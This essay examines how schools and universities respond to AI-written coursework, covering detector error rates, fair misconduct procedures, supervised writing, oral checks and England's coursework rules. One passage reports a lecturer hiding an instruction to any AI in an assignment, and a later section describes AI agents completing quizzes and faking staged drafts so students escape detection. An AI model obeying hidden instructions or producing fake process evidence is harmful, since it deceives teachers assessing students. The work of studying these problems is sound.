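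In October 2026 the news agency AFP reported that a growing number of American universities, including Yale and Cornell, had banned or discouraged detectors (carried in French in Noovo Info's *Pour ou contre l'IA pour les devoirs?*, 2026). The University of Wisconsin–Madison tells its staff that detectors are imperfect, biased against people whose first language is not English, and unable to stop students from using AI. Cornell considers detectors unlikely to be a workable solution.

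HEPI calls the evidence for British universities to follow "overwhelming". That is too strong if it refers to false flags on purely human writing, which the best detectors now rarely produce. A better reason to follow is that these detectors have trouble with writing that mixes human and AI text.

None of these universities appears to have published figures on misconduct cases, wrongful accusations or learning before and after the change. Switching off Turnitin's detector stops its false flags, but a suspicious lecturer can still paste an essay into a free online detector or rely on instinct, either of which could be worse than Turnitin's tool.

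Moorhouse and Jia (2026) report in *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* that many institutions now treat detector scores as evidence, and that some have set a score above which disciplinary action may follow. Worried students now pay people to check their scores in advance. A fixed threshold is easy to apply, but it encourages students to write to get a low score and catches honest writers whose prose scores highly.

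### Teachers who see no other way to act

Many teachers would object that universities have taken away imperfect AI detectors without replacing them. In Times Higher Education's *Banning student AI use will let original thinking flourish again*, a film lecturer complains that most students submitted AI-written critiques for homework. The lecturer thinks detectors are still inadequate, though improving fast, and is starting to agree with a colleague that homework is "no longer possible."

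Worry about false accusations can also keep faculty from acting. Fitzsimmons, who helped write an American university's guidelines on AI, told Fortune (2025) that faculty had become more hesitant to point out violations because they did not want to accuse students unfairly. If students know this, honest ones may feel foolish for following the rules.

Timothy Paustian, who teaches biology at Wisconsin–Madison, slipped a sentence into an assignment telling any AI that read it to mention the colour orange in the middle of the third paragraph. Noovo Info reported that at least 60 of his 350 students handed in work that did so. An out-of-place mention of orange is better evidence than a score based on writing style, because a student working alone has no reason to follow an instruction addressed to an AI. But the trick catches only students who paste in the whole assignment and don't read the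 answer carefully, so the number who used AI was probably higher. It will also stop working once students expect it. Paustian has practically given up conventional homework in his lower-level classes.

David Deming, a Harvard dean, has suggested accepting or even encouraging AI use and giving up on detection. This may suit some university courses, but it doesn't help a ninth-grade teacher who needs to know whether a student can write a paragraph unaided.

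The teachers' complaint is fair, and the Hingham case partly supports it, since Turnitin's flag led Petrie to check the revision history. The flag was useful because she followed it up, though she might also have caught the student by looking up two of the books he cited.

### A fair procedure, step by step

The two rulings and the OIA's advice give a school most of what it needs. Suppose a ninth-grader hands in a persuasive essay on school start times. The teacher had allowed AI for planning but not for writing, and the school's approved detector labels the essay AI-written.

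1. Write to the student before deciding on a penalty or changing the grade. The letter should name the assignment, the rule and the reason for suspicion. "You may have had a chatbot write sentences in an essay for which you could use it only to plan" is an accusation that a student can answer. "Your essay is 98% AI" is not. The student is about 14, so the school should write to the parents too. Hingham questioned its student before meeting his parents, which was lawful, but a school can easily do better.

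2. Share all the evidence and allow a few days to study it. The student should see the full detector report, an explanation of what its score means, the revision history and any earlier essays that the teacher used for comparison.

3. Hear the student's account, with an adult of the student's choice in the room. The teacher can first ask how the student went about the essay, then about its content, such as where the argument about bus timetables came from. The answers need careful handling, because a nervous student may explain their own work badly and a well-prepared one may explain a chatbot's work well.

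4. Look for evidence that doesn't depend on the style of the finished essay. Invented sources, large blocks of pasted text or a detailed admission can support the accusation, while drafts that develop over several days count in the student's favour. Pasted text alone may come from the student's own notes. Hingham's English department dealt with this in advance by telling students to write in the assigned document and not to paste in text from elsewhere. A second detector's score is not independent evidence of this kind.

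5. Decide whether it is more likely than not that the student broke the rule, and do not let the detector's score settle this alone. In the earlier example with a 5% false-positive rate, AI had written 64% of the flagged essays. That is more likely than not, yet a school that punished every flagged student would punish 90 innocent ones. It should therefore require some independent evidence for any finding, and stronger evidence for a severe penalty. If there isn't enough, the school closes the case and marks the essay normally.

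6. Match the response to the offence. For a first or minor breach, the student might redo the essay and have a lesson on what the rule allows. The OIA considers this kind of educational approach good practice. The school should explain why a harsher penalty is necessary if it chooses one, and tell the student whether the finding will count against them later. A compulsory rewrite with a reduced mark is a penalty, so it needs the same proof as any other.

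7. Offer an appeal to someone who had no part in the first decision. In a small school, that might be a senior teacher from another department or someone from the district office. This person needs the complete record and should be willing to consider new evidence, including notes that the student found later. If the appeal succeeds, the school should restore the grade and delete the finding from the student's record.

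## Supervised work, oral questioning and records of the writing process

Schnell argues that a teacher who doubts a student's essay should gather new evidence, for example by asking the student questions about it, instead of analysing the text further. He takes the idea from the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed a game in which an interrogator questions unseen respondents and tries to tell people from machines. The interrogator can follow up a surprising answer or go back to an inconsistency, whereas an AI detector can only analyse the submitted text.

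Total variation distance limits oral questioning just as it limits AI detection. In questioning, it measures how much the answers of students who wrote their essays differ from the answers of students who didn't, and the teacher can choose questions that increase this difference. "Where did the point about bus timetables come from?" will probably do this better than "What is your essay about?" Basing each question on the previous answer can't make the best possible test worse, because the teacher could always use a fixed list instead.

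Oral questioning can show that a student understands an essay without showing who wrote it. A student could have a chatbot write the essay, study it carefully and then explain it well. Understanding the argument may be the purpose of the assignment, but if the purpose is to teach students to write, the teacher needs to see them writing.

### Writing in class

Suppose a ninth-grade class of 30 has two 50-minute lessons to write a persuasive essay on school start times. On Monday the students plan and make notes, which the teacher collects. On Tuesday the teacher returns the notes, and the students write by hand or on laptops locked to a single window. If they need a third lesson, the teacher keeps the drafts overnight so nobody can finish one with a chatbot at home. Writing in class takes up lesson time, but the teacher does not need to check separately who wrote the essays.

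Supervised work shows what each student can write with the help available in the room, which can differ from what homework suggests. In the ALEKS maths records, the apparent loss of skill among older students showed up when they worked under supervision.

Supervision fails if a student hides a phone or memorises a paragraph that AI wrote the night before. Smart glasses are a newer problem. *Ofqual must move 'fast' on smart tech cheating* (Kenney, 2026) reports that England's chief exams regulator wants quick action on them but expects a ban on phones in schools to help invigilators. Ofqual's November letter to exam boards, *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026), also covers wearable technology. One teacher can't watch 30 screens, so paper is easier to supervise than laptops.

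A more serious objection is that students lose the chance to write at length. An essay written in 50 minutes is a first draft, and it favours students who write fast. Spreading the work over four lessons would give students 200 minutes and time to revise, but the teacher would have to drop something else. According to the Ipsos survey, many American teachers have already moved work into class. No school appears to have published a before-and-after study of how this affected cheating or students' writing.

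### Short oral explanations

For an oral check, the teacher calls students up one at a time, with their essays in front of them, while the rest of the class works quietly. The teacher might ask why a student chose an example, and then what evidence would weaken the argument. Computing teachers at a workshop described in *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026) discussed having students modify their own homework on the spot. In an English class, the student might rewrite the conclusion assuming that the buses can't run any later.

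The workshop's most consistent objection was scale. The times below include the changeover between students.

| Way of running the check | Calculation | Time for one assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Every student alone | 30 × 5 minutes | 150 minutes, or three lessons |
| Groups of three | 10 × 8 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Six students chosen at random | 6 × 5 minutes | 30 minutes |

A teacher with five such classes would need 12½ hours to question every student alone. Questioning a random selection takes far less time and still gives students a reason to understand their work. If each student has a one-in-five chance of selection on each assignment, about two-thirds will face questions at least once in five assignments (1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%).

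Five minutes also isn't long enough for a confident verdict. In an invented example, students who understand their essay answer each question well 80% of the time, and students who don't manage 30%. The teacher asks five questions and expects at least three good answers. If the answers are independent, about 6% of the students who understand their essay will fall short, or roughly two in every 30, and about 16% of those who don't understand it will pass. A poor performance should therefore lead to a second conversation before any penalty.

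There appear to be no trials of short oral checks in schools, and the available studies come mostly from university computing courses. In *The Conversational Exam*, Barba and Stegner (2026) had 58 students write code live in small groups while explaining their reasoning. The students could use documentation and, under supervision, AI. The exams took two days. If the examiners saw one group at a time for seven hours a day, they spent about 14 minutes per student, which would come to just over seven hours for a class of 30. A school teacher couldn't do this for every essay, though the format may be scalable for university final exams, as Barba and Stegner claim.

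Some universities have tried to save time by having AI ask the questions. In *Explain Your Code* (2026), an AI system gave 247 students in an operating systems course an oral exam on programs they had submitted. One AI agent questioned the student, another reviewed the code without seeing the exam, and a third graded the answers without direct access to the code, so a good program couldn't directly influence the oral grade.

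Students' oral scores had no clear relationship to the quality of their code (correlation −0.07), but they rose with students' average grades across their degree (correlation 0.42). We would expect this pattern if many students had submitted good code that they didn't understand. It doesn't prove that they did, because students with high grades may also be better at oral exams.

The course held 546 of these exams, which would have taken a human examiner about 137 hours at 15 minutes each. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), from New York University's business school, similarly argues that AI can now do both the questioning and the grading. A school that used such a system would be recording children's voices and letting software judge them, which raises privacy problems. New York City's policy bars staff from using AI to grade work, so it would rule out the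 AI grading.

Human examiners have trouble with consistency as well as time. According to the review of earlier studies in *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), consistent oral exams depend on a script. A script conflicts with Schnell's case for following up on whatever the student says. A reasonable compromise is to ask every student the same first two questions, with written criteria for a good answer, and leave the third open for follow-up.

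### Staged drafts with feedback

Teachers can also ask for an essay in stages, such as an outline, a first draft and a final version that responds to comments. At three minutes per outline and three per first draft, reading and commenting takes three hours for a class of 30. Unlike time spent checking for cheating, this time is also spent teaching. The teacher sees whether a student can use feedback and gets to know how the student writes.

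A set of drafts is weak evidence that the student wrote the paper if they were all produced at home. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, argues that a paraphrasing tool cannot fake the way an argument collapses and recovers over several drafts. He founded a company that sells software for documenting the writing process, so he has a commercial interest in the claim. This may be true of paraphrasing tools, but a chatbot will write a muddled first draft and three gradual improvements if asked.

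Written reflections have the same weakness. Guidance from Ireland's Higher Education Authority (HEA, 2025) calls them "extremely vulnerable to AI generation" when they stand alone. It recommends pairing them with something a teacher can test, such as oral questions or problem-solving in class. For the persuasive essay, the simplest way to do this is to have students write the first draft in class. The teacher can then compare the final version with that draft, whose origin is known, and ask about any large changes.

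Too much process evidence can overwhelm assessors. *The Perfect Storm*, a 2026 report from the UK's Quality Assurance Agency for Higher Education (QAA), quotes a staff member who said assessors feared receiving 70 pages of evidence. Some students told the agency that assessing the process felt like a check on whether they had cheated. A school could limit the amount of evidence by asking for one early draft and a single paragraph on what changed.

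### Version histories and typing records

A version history stores earlier versions of a document and the times of changes, so it is useful only if students write in the assigned document. Reading 30 histories at five minutes each would take 2½ hours, so it makes more sense to open them only when something else raises a question about the work, as the teacher in Hingham did.

Typing records are more detailed, because they log individual keystrokes and the pauses between them. Hao explains that people composing a text tend to type in bursts, stop to think, and go back to revise. Copying out a finished text leaves a different pattern, and Hao cites two 2025 studies in which typing records distinguished genuine composition from copying or AI-written answers. He thinks the method is most useful in supervised computer tests, where the exam provider controls the software.

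Homework is much harder to control. A student can retype an AI-generated essay from a phone, and an ordinary version history would show the text growing over an evening. Programs can also type out a prepared text with artificial pauses and corrections. An honest student's history can look suspicious if they dictated the essay or typed up a handwritten draft.

The privacy objection is strongest for typing records. Hao notes that keystroke patterns can identify returning writers, so a school that stores them may be holding biometric data on children. In *What UK university AI policies actually do*, Illingworth (2026) studied the policies of 96 institutions and concluded that most "promise critical thinking but deliver audit trails". Goldbach replies that drafts should serve as evidence, "not as surveillance". Schools have little reason to log every keystroke of a student's homework, and Goldbach's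 distinction is easier to believe if they use only the history the writing software already keeps, tell students who can open it and when, and delete it once the grade is final.

### Anxiety, disability and language

Oral questioning can frighten students, especially those who think they are being accused. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* describes work by Reckinger and Reckinger, who used teaching assistants to run oral exams in computing courses with hundreds of students. Stress fell after the first exam, and students across demographic groups had a positive experience. In *Explain Your Code*, students also became more favourable towards the AI exam after sitting it twice. Fourteen-year-olds may react differently, but a teacher can easily let them practise by holding an ungraded round early in the year and questioning everyone in turn, so that nobody feels singled out.

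Practice won't solve the problem for a student who stammers or needs a long time to find words. Schnell acknowledges that time pressure and verbal fluency can affect the result, and Goldbach complains that oral exams penalise people who "think slowly and write well". The QAA heard similar concerns about accessibility. A teacher can give such a student the questions on paper and let them write the answers in the room. This still produces new evidence under supervision, without testing speaking skills that the course doesn't aim to teach.

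English learners may understand an argument and still explain it badly in English. They could use their notes, answer partly in their first language if someone can interpret, or point to a passage and mark what they would change. The teacher should judge the reasoning and ignore the grammar. Opinions in a university survey were positive across groups, but that doesn't show that the scores were fair to each group, so schools should compare results for English learners and for students with disabilities.

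In-class writing also needs adjustments for some students. A student entitled to 25% extra time needs about 63 minutes for a 50-minute task, which won't fit in the lesson, so the school has to find a room and another adult. Locking down a laptop may also disable the dictation or word-prediction software that a student's official plan allows. Schools should test whether the software works on the locked-down laptop before the day of the essay.

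### What universities learned from unsupervised assessment

British universities kept using remote exams after the COVID lockdowns ended. In *Widespread use of summative online unsupervised remote (SOUR) examinations*, Newton and Draper (2025) used freedom of information requests to survey this use. Of 119 universities, 93 had used remote online exams in some form in 2023–24. Of the 90 that answered a question about monitoring, 67 used no remote monitoring or locked browser for any of these exams. Many expected students to follow exam rules at home but did not try to enforce them.

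Of the 67 universities that gave plans for the following year, 47 did not intend to reduce the number of remote unsupervised exams. In August 2026 the think tank Policy Exchange called for universities to end these exams immediately, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report* (2026).

England's higher education regulator, the Office for Students, took up the issue in November. *Making AI work for students* (2026), a joint project with the sector body Advance HE, draws on conversations held between June and September. According to Goldbach, 244 staff and 91 students from at least 127 institutions took part. The report concludes that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without showing the knowledge the assessments are meant to test. It also says universities usually can't prove whether a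 student followed their AI policy.

The research consists of discussions and case studies, so it doesn't measure how many students have passed courses this way, but it supports the narrower point that staff at many institutions see the same weakness. The regulator recommends secure assessment as often the most effective answer, and its definition includes presentations and other controlled tasks as well as closed-book exams. The headline of Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) emphasised exams. Rust (2026) responded in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater* that protecting the integrity of assessment does not mean scrapping coursework.

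Universities are changing how they assess students, but slowly. *The Perfect Storm* cites surveys in which 32% of students in 2024 and 65% in 2026 said AI had changed how they were assessed. Staff told the agency that oral exams, process portfolios and more frequent tasks take much longer to run and mark, and that large in-person exams need rooms they don't have. McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI*, found the regulator's conclusions fairly obvious and thought universities needed more help carrying them out. None of this work shows whether students learned more once assessment became secure.

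### Secured and open assessments across a whole course

Under its two-lane model, the University of Sydney limits the need for supervision by planning assessment across a whole degree. Secured assessments take place in person under supervision and confirm at important points that students have learned what the degree requires. Open assessments are for practice and learning, and students may use AI in them. The university doesn't have to secure every essay, because it no longer relies on each one to certify what a student can do.

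The University of Bath has adopted a similar model. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026), a commentary by staff of the two bodies behind the regulator's report, says the model has made Bath's assessments more resilient but gives no figures. The QAA found that universities more often describe such models in policy than show them working in practice. Newcastle University also tells staff to look at a programme's assessments as a whole and to use high-stakes exams only where they are absolutely necessary.

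A school could apply the same idea to a year of ninth-grade English. Suppose a class of 30 students completes ten pieces of work. Questioning each student alone for five minutes on every piece would take 25 hours. If the teacher instead secured four pieces, say three written in class and one with an oral check, the questioning would take 2½ hours. The grade would be based on those four pieces, and students could write the other six at home, at greater length, and get comments on them.

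This design addresses part of the "Talk is cheap" objection, since the grade no longer depends on students obeying a label. But students may skip work that doesn't count, or have a chatbot do it. The teacher can link the ungraded work to the graded work, for example by having students write an essay at home and then answer a new objection to it in class. A student who didn't think through the essay would be less prepared for the graded part.

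### How England's exam boards handle coursework

England's coursework rules already combine teacher supervision with a signed declaration that the work is the student's own. Ofqual advises exam boards to consider other controls too. A board can set the task itself, or tie it to a specific context or set of data that is harder for a chatbot to use. It can also have students sign a statement before they start that they understand the rules.

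Each control can cause other problems. Ofqual warns that a more specific task may increase other kinds of cheating, and that moderators who focus on finding AI may give less attention to the rest of their job. Controls also have to work in every school, including those with few spare rooms or computers. If no proportionate measure is effective, the board may need to replace or remove the assessment.

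*Student AI confessions prompted rethink, says Bauckham* (Chowen, 2026) reports that Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's head, called removing coursework entirely the "ultimate sanction". Students had privately told him that they used AI and begged him not to tell their teachers, and he had begun to worry about the long-term future of coursework. Many teachers urged him to keep it because students can learn a lot from a long project. An exam may give a more trustworthy grade, but it can't replace that experience.

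Ofqual has so far tightened its position without abolishing coursework. In July Bauckham promised "far more scrutiny" of proposals for written coursework in reformed qualifications (Dyson, 2026). In November he warned students that they could lose a whole GCSE or A level for undisclosed AI help (Tes, *Ofqual*, 2026). On 30 November Ofqual (2026) opened a consultation on how to assess the new GCSEs that schools will teach from September 2029. Severe penalties may deter some students, but they make it more important that a teacher has seen enough of the work to judge a disputed case fairly.

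### When an AI agent can do the coursework

A student using an ordinary chatbot has to copy the question into it and copy the answer back. An AI agent can open a school's learning platform, read the instructions, answer the quiz, post in the discussion and upload an essay while the student does something else.

AI agents can log in, complete quizzes and spend time on a page, so records of these activities no longer show that the student was there. An agent can also save an outline on Monday and a rough draft on Wednesday, which makes a history that grows over several days weaker evidence that the student wrote the work. It can write the student's reflection too. Questions that refer to last week's lesson offer some protection, unless the student gives the agent the class notes.

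AI agents do not affect work that students do in front of a teacher, so supervised writing and live questions become more valuable. Homework can still be useful practice, but marks for completing it may only reward students for using an agent. Making homework count for less won't necessarily solve this. Ofqual notes that students may consider AI acceptable when an assessment seems unimportant, even if the rules forbid it. A ten-minute class quiz on the skill practised at home gives students a better reason to do the work.

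Fully online schools have the hardest problem because they have no classroom in which to supervise work. They can question students over live video, but the camera may not show a second screen or an earpiece. Remote monitoring software can reduce cheating, according to research cited by Newton and Draper, but students have complained about their privacy and their experience of it. Bringing students to a local test centre a few times a year would give firmer evidence, though families would have to travel and the school would have to pay for supervision.
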